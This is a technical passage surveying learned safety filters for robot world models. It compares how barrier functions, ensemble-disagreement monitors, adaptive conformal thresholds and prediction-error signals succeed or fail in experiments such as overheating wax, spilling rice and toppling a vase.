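| κ | Goal reached | No collision | Success | Steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 88.2% | 46.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.05 | 86.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| 0.2 | 91.4% | 82.0% | 75.6% | 37.9% |
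| 1 | 99.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% | 19.7% |

The best of 35 classifier settings had a 63.6% success rate on the same task. The success rates at κ = 0.05 and κ = 0.2 are too close to tell apart, but κ = 0.05 caused fewer collisions, so it would be the better choice where a collision is worse than an unfinished plan. Even at κ = 0.05, 13% of the plans collided, so someone would still have to check each plan geometrically before the arm carried it out.

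The barrier's success rate rose to 83.8% with four possible obstacle positions but fell to 33.0% when obstacles had random positions and sizes. Under matching conditions, the older planner with a classifier, which Ravula and Ramesh reproduced, succeeded in 70.5% of 1,000 random problems. In the most general setting, then, the barrier did much worse than the method it was meant to replace.

### What smoothness costs

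A barrier filter relies on the slope of the learned value as well as its sign. Suppose the learned function in the worked example has the right current value but only half the true slope, so it predicts 0.5 − 0.2a. The switching filter with a threshold of zero still decides correctly about a = 1, because the predicted value (0.3) and the true value (0.1) are both positive. But the barrier filter now allows a = 0.5 instead of 0.25, so h falls to 0.3 instead of 0.4.

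A single error of this size is harmless, and a small κ leaves room for larger ones. With κ = 0.2, the filter would let the robot use up its whole margin in one step only if the learned slope were less than a fifth of the true one. With κ = 0.5, half the true slope would be enough. An error in direction is worse, because the filter would then treat movements towards the danger as improvements, whatever the value of κ. This is a serious concern because the learned world model in Bolla's experiments ranked a safe proposal above an unsafe one no more often than chance.

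A barrier function's slope is also harder to learn than its sign because it requires data about many actions from similar states, including actions that the fallback policy would never take. When Nakamura and colleagues left the nominal policy's actions out of the training data, spills appeared. Including those actions doesn't fully solve the problem, because the filter changes where the robot goes and may lead it to states that neither policy visited in training.

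In Ravula and Ramesh's random-obstacle task, the barrier had learned from a planner that ignored obstacles, and h averaged −0.28 before correction during filtered planning. The rule is of little use at such a state, because with κ = 0.2 it only requires the next value to be at least 0.8 × (−0.28) = −0.22, which is still well inside the region the barrier marks as unsafe. A barrier keeps a robot in the safe set but isn't designed to bring it back quickly after it has left. The filter on the real arm has some protection against this, since its fallback policy takes over when no sampled action satisfies the rule. For their planner, Ravula and Ramesh suggest retraining the barrier on recorded steps of the corrected planner, but they have not yet tried this.

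Correct slopes in latent space are not enough to certify that the physical robot is safe. Mootz and colleagues describe additional margins for this purpose, which depend on the model's error and on what the encoder leaves out.

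## What happens when the latent state omits the hazard?

An encoder that compresses camera images into a few hundred numbers must omit some information, and developers seldom choose which. If the latent state records where a pan is but not how hot it is, two otherwise identical scenes with the pan at 60°C and at 80°C have the same latent state. A filter that uses that state makes the same decision for both, even if the hotter pan has already burned its contents.

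### States that a filter cannot tell apart

The fiber of a latent state z is the set of all physical states that the encoder maps to z. Most differences within a fiber, such as a change in lighting, don't affect safety. Mootz and colleagues call a fiber contaminated for an action a if a is safe from some of its states and harmful from others. Safety values, barrier functions and monitors of the world model's errors all compute their output from z and a, so each gives one answer for the whole fiber, however well it is designed. Refusing the action blocks a harmless movement from some states, and accepting it lets a failure through from others.

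A latent state can omit a hazard because the sensors never captured it or because the encoder discarded it. If the encoder discarded a block that is plainly visible in the images, a second encoder could recover it from the same images. But if two physical states produce identical observations, any encoder that receives only those observations must map both states to the same z. For example, no encoder could recover the contents of a closed, opaque bottle from one photograph. Memory helps in some cases, because a robot that watched someone fill the bottle has an earlier observation that shows what is inside.

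Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways missing information makes a latent filter fail. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the robot is already in the failure set. In a prediction gap, they reveal a failure once it has happened but not whether an action is about to cause one. They built a hardware experiment for each gap.

### A pan on a hotplate

Kim and colleagues studied the estimation gap with the wax task, in which the filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed about 72°C. Colour images show little of the wax's temperature until it overheats, when it often looks melted. They recorded 180 trajectories in which an operator moved the pan straight up or down, and trained two recurrent world models on them, one with colour images only and one with colour and infrared images. They trained a safety value and a fallback policy in each model. The nominal policy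 held the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating.

Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time. The filter with colour images failed to lift it in 17.

A late alarm doesn't explain most of this. The colour filter intervened at an average infrared brightness of 0.59, well below the limit of 0.75, although the values varied widely. Its fallback policy then usually left the pan where it was. A separate test, in which both world models predicted 16 steps ahead on held-out recordings, suggests a likely reason. The models missed similar shares of the true failures, 18% for colour and 20% with infrared added. But the colour model predicted overheating in 17% of the cases that stayed safe, compared with less than 1% for the model with infrared. One of these false alarms came from a recording in which the arm lifted the pan. If the model predicts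 overheating even when the arm lifts the pan, the fallback policy can't identify lifting as the safer action.

Memory might have helped here, since a pan that has stood on a hotplate for several minutes is probably hot. However, the five observations that start each imagined sequence cover only 1.3 seconds, which is probably too short to show how long the pan had been heating.

In a simulated version of the problem, a vehicle starts inside a hot zone and has to leave before its heat passes a limit. Infrared images show its heat throughout, but in colour images an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it has left the zone. The fallback policy trained with infrared images drives out, but the one trained with colour images stays inside, because its classifier can recognise overheating only in images from outside the zone. Imagined trajectories that stay inside therefore keep a good margin,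 and the policy with the highest safety value is one under which overheating goes undetected. A developer who checked only the filter's own scores would not notice the problem.

### Measuring what an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues propose a test for estimation gaps that a developer can run before deploying the robot. It estimates the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

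I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the difference between them. If a tenth of all frames are failures, H(Y) is 0.47 bits, so I(Y; X) ranges from 0 when the observation carries no information about the label to 0.47 bits when it determines the label. Dividing I(Y; X) by H(Y) gives a score from 0 to 1.

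H(Y | X) can't be computed exactly for images, but it can be estimated with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. The estimate is the probe's average error (the cross-entropy) on held-out data, measured after calibrating its probabilities. This error can't be smaller than the true H(Y | X), so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

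| Sensor | Wax: score | Wax: accuracy | Rice: score | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 0.962 | 99.4% |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.801 | 96.9% | 0.221 | 83.8% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 0.968 | 99.5% |

For the wax, the colour camera's score of 0.221 is a much better measure of the problem than its 87% accuracy, because failures are rare. When a tenth of the frames are failures, a probe that labels every frame "safe" is 90% accurate but has a score of 0.

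A low score on this test can also mean that the information is present in a form that a linear probe can't extract. The wax scores come from only 40 recordings, four of which were used for evaluation. The test needs correct labels, which for the wax came from the infrared camera. It also doesn't detect prediction gaps. In the rice experiment, the colour camera still scored 0.962 because it shows spilled rice clearly.

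### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

One remedy for an estimation gap is to add the missing sensor to the robot. Kim and colleagues tested an alternative that uses the infrared camera only while collecting training data. Their world model takes in colour images but has to reconstruct both the colour and infrared images from its latent state, so the filter needs only the colour camera at run time.

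With this filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour images still revealed little about the temperature, and the new encoder's mutual-information score was 0.15, no better than before. However, the F1 score for predicted safety outcomes rose from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model that had infrared as an input. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether the improvement came from a better latent state or better predicted dynamics.

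Lifting is the right response whether the pan is at 60°C or 71°C, and a filter doesn't have to tell the states of a fiber apart if one action is safe from all of them. The infrared reconstruction may have taught the model that lifting leads to cooler wax from any starting point. The remedy would probably fail where the right response depends on the hidden quantity, for example if a robot had to swerve left or right around an obstacle that its camera doesn't show.

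The filter trained with infrared but running on colour images was more cautious than the one with infrared input. It intervened at an average brightness of 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21), while the filter with infrared input intervened at 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07), just before the limit. If brightness rises evenly over the infrared camera's range of 57 to 77°C, these averages correspond to about 67°C and 71°C. The more cautious filter would often stop a cook from heating the wax to 70°C.

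### A bottle that may be empty

The experiment on the prediction gap used the rice task, in which an opaque bottle was full in half of the 650 training recordings and empty in the other half. A wrist camera can't distinguish the two cases until rice falls out, but a touch sensor on the gripper's finger can, presumably because a full bottle presses on it differently.

In this experiment, the nominal policy proposed a sequence of 16 actions, the world model predicted the outcome, and a classifier estimated the probability of a spill at each predicted step. With the filter on, the robot carried out the first half of the sequence if the highest probability stayed below a threshold, and otherwise stopped moving. The filter used no learned safety value. Kim and colleagues first switched the filter off to study the predictions alone, and let the policy, which they had trained to spill, tilt a full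 bottle 50 times.

The colour model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with the touch sensor did so for only one. Hidden contents don't fully explain the colour model's low estimates, because half of the bottles in the data were empty. Without seeing the contents, a well-calibrated model would give a probability of about 0.5 to a motion that always empties a full bottle.

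On held-out recordings, the two models had similar F1 scores (0.988 and 0.991), probably because most recorded moments are easy to classify. The difference appeared only in the moments just before a spill, so the usual summary statistics would not have shown it.

The remedy here left the world model unchanged and set the threshold by conformal calibration, with the 50 spills as calibration data and a permitted miss rate δ of 12%. The rule described earlier takes the 6th smallest predicted probability, since 0.12 × 51 is 6.12. That came to 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour model, so the colour filter stopped any motion with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more. Each filter then faced 50 full and 50 empty bottles:

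| Filter | Full bottles it let the arm pour | Empty bottles it let the arm pour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

The filter with touch and the filter with colour alone each let through 7 of 50 spills, close to the 6 expected. The filter with touch still allowed most of the harmless movements, while the colour-only filter allowed few. The colour-only filter also passed full and empty bottles at almost the same rate, as one would expect if both map to the same latent state, so calibration makes such a filter safer only by making it block nearly everything.

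Another approach is to train the filter against the worst of several plausible predictions. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) reports that this improved safety in a deterministic task whose only uncertainty came from hidden information and model errors. This approach also relies on caution, because the filter has to treat the bottle as full when its contents are hidden.

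### Overlap, a measure of forced refusals

In the pan and bottle experiments, the sensor never captured the hazard. Mootz and colleagues studied a case in which the camera captures the hazard but the encoder discards it. A planner with a world model pushes a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze that contains one block, placed at random in each episode. The block is visible in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. Each action consists of five pushes and counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

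Counting contaminated fibers in recorded data would measure what a latent state loses, but this is impossible when the latent state is continuous, because no two recorded moments have exactly the same latent values. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states into 100 clusters and similar actions into 9 bins, which makes 900 cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. For example, if 55 safe transitions fall into a cell with no hazards, 30 into a cell with two hazards, and 15 into a cell with one hazard, the overlap is (30 + 15)/100, or 45%.

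The overlap is a floor on refusals for any filter that makes one decision per cell, and the proof is short:

1. To accept no recorded hazard, such a filter must refuse every cell that contains one, and with it every safe transition in that cell.
2. Those safe transitions are exactly the ones that the overlap counts, and a filter that refuses only those cells reaches the floor.

A trained classifier can go below the floor because it can classify two points in the same cell differently. The overlap also depends on the grid, and a single hazard in a cell has the same effect on the overlap as a hundred. The overlap is useful mainly for comparing latent states on the same data with the same number of cells.

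### Three places for the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared the three designs in the maze. The designs use the safety labels to train a classifier on a frozen world model, the world model itself, or a separate encoder, which here outputs only 20 numbers. All three filters used conformal calibration with a permitted miss rate of 2%.

| Measure | Classifier on frozen model | Labels added to model training | Separate safety encoder |
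|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The first filter met its 2% bound and still accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. This could happen because the calibration controls the average miss rate over all hazards, and most hazards in the maze were collisions with walls, which the filter nearly always caught. The overall miss rate would rise if a user moved the robot to a place with more blocks. Calibrating on block hazards alone would restore the bound for them, but the filter would then refuse far more safe actions, and the developer would have to know in advance that the filter was worse at catching block hazards.

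A further test confirmed that the first latent state omitted the block. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The second filter distinguished the two scenes in 10% of the pairs, and the third did so in 86%.

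In runs with the planner, the ball reached as many goals with the separate-encoder filter as without a filter, while block contacts fell from 11% to 1% of episodes and wall contacts fell from 37% to 6%. The other two filters had fewer wall contacts, at most 1%, because they stopped the ball before it reached the goal or made contact in 61% and 68% of the runs with a reachable goal.

The refusal rates depend on the classifier as well as the latent state. Given the exact positions of the ball and the block, which omit nothing, the same small classifier still refused 26% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. The separate encoder's advantage also depends on how strict the filter is. With a permitted miss rate of 20%, all three designs refused about 4% of safe actions, while at 0.2% they refused 67%, 64% and 28%.

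These results come from one simulated maze and one world model. The first two latent states each come from a single training run, and the second design was tried with only one weight for the safety labels, so a higher weight might have preserved the block. The labels also required the researchers to simulate braking after every recorded action, which is easy in a simulator but laborious on a real arm. The ranking of the designs may not hold elsewhere, but the finding that a filter can meet its overall bound while missing one kind of hazard is more general, because it follows from how the calibration averages.

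### Why training to predict can lose a hazard

The world model dropped the block even though the block appeared in the images. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a compressed state may keep enough information to reconstruct images or earn a good average reward and still lack what is needed to predict a hazard. Models that predict only their own next latent state have even less need to keep information about hazards.

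Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that such a model can reach the lowest possible training loss while discarding everything that a controller most needs. Their proof concerns unstable modes, directions in which a small deviation grows unless the controller corrects it, like the lean of a balanced pole. Take a system with two variables, a lean p and a position s:

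p′ = 1.5p + a

s′ = 0.5s + a

Suppose the encoder keeps only s, so z = s. The transition model z′ = 0.5z + a then predicts the next latent state with zero error. To keep the encoder from producing a constant output, the training loss also includes a term that pushes the latent states towards a standard normal distribution. If s is normally distributed in the data, rescaling it satisfies this term too. Both parts of the loss are then at their minimum, but with no corrective action, a lean of 0.1 grows to 5.8 in ten steps while z doesn't change. A perfect prediction score therefore doesn't guarantee that the latent state includes the hazard.

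The proof shows only that this can happen. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, a simple feedback controller based on a standard model's latent state failed in all ten trials. But a planner that searched over action sequences in the same model succeeded in all ten, so the latent state had kept some of the relevant information.

Toso and colleagues address this by also training the model to reconstruct the actions taken between two latent states. The encoder then has to keep whatever the actions influence, and the feedback controller's success rate rose from 0% to 100%. The proof again covers linear systems with exact reconstruction. The remedy protects only what the robot's actions can affect, which leaves out many hazards. In the maze, for example, pushing the ball doesn't move the block, and the first design's world model lost the block even though it was trained with this remedy.

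Clutter in the image can cause the latent state to omit important objects. In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) added two coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the camera image in several simulated tasks. In one task, where a thin arm reaches for a target, a standard JEPA model succeeded in 86% of trials without the rectangles and 7% when it trained and ran with them. Images decoded from its latent state no longer showed the arm. The researchers' own model divides the latent state into a part that the robot's actions affect and a part that they don't, and plans with only the first part. It succeeded in 48% of trials with the rectangles. But the design assumes that things outside the robot's control never affect it, and the researchers note that a person working next to the robot would break this assumption. A safety filter that read only the controllable part would probably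 miss that person. The filter could read both parts, but the researchers did not test this.

### Pretrained vision encoders

Another option is to use a pretrained encoder such as DINOv2, whose general features may include the hazard. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* tested five such sets of features in simulation, with the encoder either frozen or fine-tuned while the safety value was learned. In the closed-loop tests, a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand, and two kinds of car had to drive past obstacles to a goal. Each filter ran for 50 episodes and was scored by the average number of time steps per episode spent in the failure set.

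Filters with frozen encoders did not reliably help. In the simpler driving task, the car spent 8.2 steps in collision without a filter and slightly more with four of the six frozen-encoder filters, which included one whose encoder was trained for the task. Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. With the best encoder in the simpler task, a version of DINOv2 that summarises the whole image in one vector, fine-tuning cut the time in collision from 5.0 steps to 0.6.

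The frozen features still contained information about the obstacle. In the same task, classifiers built on three of the frozen encoders produced scores that correlated with the true distance to the obstacle at 0.96 or higher, yet the filters built on those encoders were among the four that did worse than no filter. The algorithm did not learn a good safety value from the information it had. The researchers suggest that very large feature vectors dilute the relevant signal, and a vector ten or a hundred times longer than necessary would plausibly make the value harder to learn. A developer who checks only whether a classifier can detect the hazard from the latent state could therefore approve an encoder that makes a poor filter.

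In the harder driving task, however, fine-tuning lowered the success rate of five of the six filters. With the best DINOv2 version, the time in hazardous areas fell from 49 steps to 31, but the car reached its goal in only 26% of episodes, compared with 44% with the frozen encoder and 100% with no filter. Fine-tuning also changes the latent state, so the developer has to retrain any transition model trained on the old one or do without its predictions. A separate safety encoder like the one in the maze leaves the planner's world model intact but gives the filter no transition model for its own latent state, so the filter can anticipate hazards only as far ahead as its labels cover.

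## What happens when the model predicts wrongly?

A filter can fail even if the latent state contains the hazard, because the transition model can predict the wrong next state. The filter uses these predictions both to learn the safety value V and to check proposed actions. A wrong prediction at run time affects a single decision, but an error during training becomes part of V and affects every later decision near that state.

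### Why optimistic errors survive training

The safety Bellman equation takes the maximum value over actions, so it favours errors that make an action look safe. Suppose a bag of sweets is about to spill, and all ten of the robot's possible actions lead to a spill, with value −1. The model is right about nine of them but wrongly predicts that the tenth keeps the sweets in the bag, with value 0.5. The maximum is then 0.5, so with a current margin of 0.4, V is 0.4 instead of −1. The filter lets the nominal policy continue into a situation with no escape, and the fallback policy has learned to choose the tenth action, which spills the sweets. If each action had an independent 5% chance of such an error, about 40% of the states where all ten actions lead to failure would look safe.

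Seo and colleagues show an error of this kind with a simulated car that has to avoid two regions. The world model's training data never showed the car entering one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the next predicted images showed the car in a safe place outside the region. A safety value trained on such sequences treats driving into the region as harmless. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that, in their method, even a perfectly computed V would only assure that the robot tries its hardest to avoid failure in its own representation of the world.

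A pessimistic error about one action does little harm as long as another action still looks safe, because V takes the maximum over actions. V is too low only when the model wrongly predicts that every escape will fail, as it did in the variant of the car experiment whose recordings contained no right turns.

This error causes unnecessary interventions, since the filter takes over when a right turn could still save the car. If the car starts outside the enlarged unsafe set, the error should not cause a crash. If it starts inside, the fallback policy may not find the right turn that would save it. Missing data can lead to errors in either direction. In Seo and colleagues' example, the model predicted an escape that didn't exist, while here it failed to predict a real one.

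### Where models are confidently wrong

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied where prediction errors occur. They trained a video world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and kept ten other tasks for testing. By hallucination they mean a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. They describe three forms:

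- The encoder replaces an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. For example, it may encode a new maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- The transition model ignores the action and predicts much the same future whatever the robot does. A filter that uses such a model cannot tell a safe action from a harmful one.
- Over many steps, the prediction drifts into impossible events, such as a ball in the video game Pong that jumps back into play after a point.

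All three were most common where the model had seen little data. This is a problem for safety filters, because recordings usually contain few failures and few of the moments just before them.

Hansen and Wang also tested three warning signals that need no labels. One decodes the predicted latent state into an image, re-encodes that image and measures how far the result is from the original prediction. Another measures how much the prediction varies when the model starts from different random noise. Across 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the size of the prediction error. Hansen and Wang didn't test safety filters or real robots.

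On the ten new tasks, the encoder's squared error was initially more than a hundred times as large as on familiar ones, but fine-tuning on more data brought it down to nearly the same level. Four pretrained image encoders did almost as well on the new tasks as on the familiar ones. A pretrained encoder may therefore avoid the first form of hallucination, but the transition model still has to learn from the robot's own recordings, which fits the explanation of the M&M's failure.

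The kind of data mattered too. Hansen and Wang fine-tuned the model on 50 new recordings per task and measured how well a planner performed with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.28 before fine-tuning, 0.23 after fine-tuning on random actions and 0.36 after fine-tuning on expert demonstrations. Fine-tuning on actions chosen to visit the places where a warning signal was highest gave a score of 0.33. This is an easy way to find gaps in the data in a simulator, but a real robot that sought out the situations its model predicts worst could cause the accidents that the filter should prevent.

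A common warning sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same prediction task from different random starting weights. The networks should agree where training data is plentiful and disagree elsewhere. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works for the recurrent models used in Dreamer. They trained models on four simulated movement tasks, used them to predict 50-step sequences, and replayed the same actions in the simulator to measure the error in the predicted body positions.

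When a sequence started in an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the level of familiar states, while the position error kept growing. Plots of the latent states suggest that this happened because the imagined sequence drifted back towards familiar regions, where the networks' predictions agreed with each other but no longer matched the real future. Berger and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative. By contrast, a model that worked directly on joint positions and speeds became unstable in an unfamiliar state, and its ensemble's predictions disagreed strongly.

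The recurrent models also overestimated rewards, probably because the familiar regions were those of successful behaviour. Safety values may become too optimistic in the same way, although Berger and colleagues measured rewards, not safety values. Such optimism is plausible when most recordings end well, because a sequence that drifts back to familiar states then drifts back to safe ones. But the imagined sequences in latent filters are shorter, at most 25 steps in the experiments described so far, which leaves less time for the drift.

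These results don't contradict the correlation of 0.80. Hansen and Wang compared different sequences, all 24 frames long, and found that the signals identified the ones with larger errors. Berger and colleagues followed the error along a single sequence. A signal can identify difficult situations well without showing how far a predicted future has departed from reality.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

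Seo and colleagues use ensemble disagreement to keep the robot away from anything the model can't predict. Their method, UNISafe, works in four steps:

1. It trains five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the present one and the action. Each outputs a bell curve, with a most likely value and a spread.
2. It measures their disagreement u as the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If all the networks predict the same wide curve, the outcome is random but the networks agree, and u is zero. If they predict narrow curves in different places, u is large.
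3. It replaces the margin l(z) with min{l(z), w(u_max − u)}, where w is a positive constant. A state now belongs to the failure set if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds the limit u_max.
4. It trains V and the fallback policy as before, with this new margin.

Because V accounts for future states, the filter can turn the robot away before it reaches a region of high disagreement. The worst-margin rule also helps with the problem that Berger and colleagues found, because a sequence counts as a failure if u exceeds the limit for a single step, even if the disagreement then falls. But if the prediction drifts without u exceeding the limit, the method does not detect the error.

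Conformal calibration sets u_max from held-out recordings. For each recording, the method finds the level of disagreement that only a small share of the steps exceed. It then sets u_max so that only a small share of these levels exceed it. Because all of these recordings are familiar, the method guarantees a limit on false alarms for familiar data, but not that the filter will detect unfamiliar situations.

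Seo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to stay out of two strips, one at the top and one at the bottom of the scene. The training data was 1,000 recordings in which the car never entered either strip, so the filter could recognize danger only by how unfamiliar a state was. They compared the disagreement signal with one that estimates how common a state is in the training data.

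| Signal | Safe states judged safe | Unsafe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, calibrated limit | 93% | 95% |
| Disagreement, limit 0.3 higher | 98% | 43% |
| Disagreement, limit 0.3 lower | 85% | 96% |
| How common the state and action are | 98% | 87% |
| How common the predicted state is | 99% | 56% |

The last row shows what goes wrong when a monitor checks only the predicted state. The model tends to predict a familiar state even from an unfamiliar situation, so the prediction looks normal. A monitor also has to check the state and action that led to the prediction. The limit needs to be set carefully too, because the filter missed more than half of the unsafe states when the limit was 0.3 too high.

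The block-plucking test described earlier also included variants of the design. A version trained only on successful runs, which had to treat every failure as unfamiliar, failed in 28% of the tests, compared with 20% for the standard version. So disagreement could not replace failure data in this task. A version that didn't separate ignorance from randomness failed in 18% of the tests but left 28% of the tasks unfinished, while the standard version left 8% unfinished.

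A real robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 720 recordings, only 90 of which showed a collapse. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the ordinary latent filter. A human operator could still tilt and pull blocks carefully with UNISafe on.

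Seo and colleagues point out that predictions can be wrong even where the data is plentiful and the networks agree. The ensemble is also separate from the world model, so it may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs while it works.

### Adjusting the threshold from the filter's own mistakes

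*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) objects that avoiding everything unfamiliar keeps a robot out of places that may be harmless. Its method, ACoFi, leaves V unchanged and changes the minimum value an action needs to pass the filter.

When the robot takes an action, the filter has a predicted value for it. One step later, the filter can use the new observation to recompute the right-hand side of the discounted Bellman equation from the latent state the robot actually reached. If the recomputed value is lower than the predicted one, the prediction was too optimistic, and the difference is its error. ACoFi records these errors and uses a high quantile of them, such as the value that 80% of them stay below, as a safety allowance. If that allowance is 0.3 and the ordinary threshold is 0.1, an action needs a predicted value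 of about 0.4 to pass the filter.

Ordinary conformal calibration doesn't suit consecutive steps in a changing environment, so ACoFi uses adaptive conformal inference, a 2021 technique that keeps adjusting the quantile used as the error allowance. In the car experiment, the permitted miss rate was 20% and the step size was 0.05. Each miss, meaning an error above the allowance, lowers the working miss rate by 4 percentage points, and each step without a miss raises it by 1 point. Starting from 20%, five misses in a row bring the rate to zero. The allowance then becomes infinite, and the fallback policy takes over until the rate recovers.

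In a simulated car task, Huriot and colleagues trained with constant speed and steering, then varied both at random during the test. With both disturbances, the value fell below the threshold in 3.4 of about 600 steps per run with a fixed threshold and in 2.4 with ACoFi. ACoFi used the fallback policy for 26 steps, compared with 18 for the fixed threshold. The difference was larger in a harder simulated task, in which a car looks for goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

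| Filter | Steps with negative safety value | Steps under the fallback policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, 20% miss rate | 36 | 424 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, 10% miss rate | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

ACoFi kept the safety value higher than the fixed threshold did, without using the fallback policy much more often. But both filters kept the car from reaching about four in five goals. More importantly, the counts of unsafe steps come from the learned V, the same function the filter uses to choose actions. If V is too high in some region, steps there count as safe. The experiment therefore shows that ACoFi keeps its own estimate of safety high, but not that it prevents collisions.

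The method has the same weakness in operation. It compares two values that both come from the learned V, so it detects a mistake only if they disagree. Suppose V was trained with a wrong model and assigns 0.8 to both a doomed state and the next state. The error is then zero, and the threshold doesn't change.

### Measuring the prediction error directly

*When World Models Lie* proposes a signal that doesn't depend on V. At each step the world model has predicted a latent state ẑ, and the encoder then produces the latent state z from the new observation. The distance between them is the model's error at that step. The filter uses this distance as follows:

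1. It adds the latest distance to a list and uses adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius that most distances should stay within.
2. It caps the radius at a limit calibrated on held-out recordings, because a large ball in latent space would contain points that correspond to no physical situation. At the start, when the list is nearly empty, it uses this limit as the radius.
3. It predicts the next latent state for the proposed action and searches the ball of that radius around it for the lowest safety value. The search moves downhill along the slope of V and returns to the ball whenever it steps outside.
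4. It passes the action only if this lowest value exceeds ε. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

Suppose V is 0.5 at the predicted state and falls by at most 0.2 per unit of distance. Within a radius of 0.5 around that state, the lowest possible value is 0.4. Within a radius of 2, the limit in the simulated arm experiment, it is 0.1. That is below the experiment's threshold of 0.15, so the filter refuses the action. The filter is therefore almost unchanged when the model is accurate and becomes more cautious when it is inaccurate. The accompanying theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius, but it does not limit how often the robot fails.

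The search slows the filter to 39.6 milliseconds per step on a fast graphics card, compared with 17 to 18 for the ordinary latent filter, UNISafe and ACoFi. This is fast enough for the robot, which acts 15 times a second and so has about 67 milliseconds per step. A robot that acted 30 times a second would need a faster search.

### A car, a vase and a tomato

The Stanford group compared the four filters in three settings. In the simplest, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times faster than in training. The new filter steered the car away in time, but the other three let it hit the obstacle. The measured prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, while ACoFi's error signal stayed at zero for several steps. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it and stayed below its limit until the collision, probably because the positions,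 headings and actions in the zone were all familiar and the networks, trained on the same recordings, had all learned the same speed. This single example was constructed to expose the weaknesses of the other signals, so it shows that they can fail but not how often.

In the second setting, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which failed. The researchers disturbed the model by halving or doubling its time step, or by giving it camera images that were two or four steps old. Without these disturbances, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. With the disturbances, it had the highest success rate and failed much less often than the ordinary latent filter and ACoFi.

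UNISafe had the lowest failure rate under the disturbances, but it often left the task unfinished. Its disagreement signal repeatedly crossed the limit, and each time the fallback policy took over, until the arm stalled. The signal was too high here, although the same kind of signal was too low on the slippery surface. The Stanford group suggests that a task with more camera data, a wider choice of actions and frequent contact makes disagreement more likely. Both results make sense if disagreement measures how unfamiliar a situation is, which is only loosely related to error.

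The researchers argue that a task their filter leaves unfinished does less damage than a toppled vase, because the robot can try again. That is reasonable for a vase on a shelf, but a user whose robot rarely finishes its tasks may switch the filter off.

The hardware test used the tomato-and-dustpan task. The researchers trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed recordings. For each of three conditions, they replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs. Replaying the successes showed whether a filter would spoil a successful motion.

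- **Familiar conditions:** All four filters rescued a significant number of the failures.
- **A sudden jerk that throws the tomato:** ACoFi prevented few failures, like the ordinary latent filter. UNISafe and the new filter prevented many, since the motion was both unfamiliar and hard to predict.
- **Camera images ten steps old, about 0.7 seconds:** The new filter still rescued a significant number, and the best of the others rescued half as many. Old images look like ordinary images, so the ensemble had little reason to disagree, but they no longer matched the predicted effects of the robot's commands.

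With 20 recorded failures per condition, each rescue rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The replays also favour UNISafe, as the Stanford group notes. A recording continues whatever the filter does, so the arm can't get stuck as it did with the vase. The group ran the other methods itself, with the same threshold for all of them in each experiment, and an independent comparison might rank them differently.

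### When the warning comes too late

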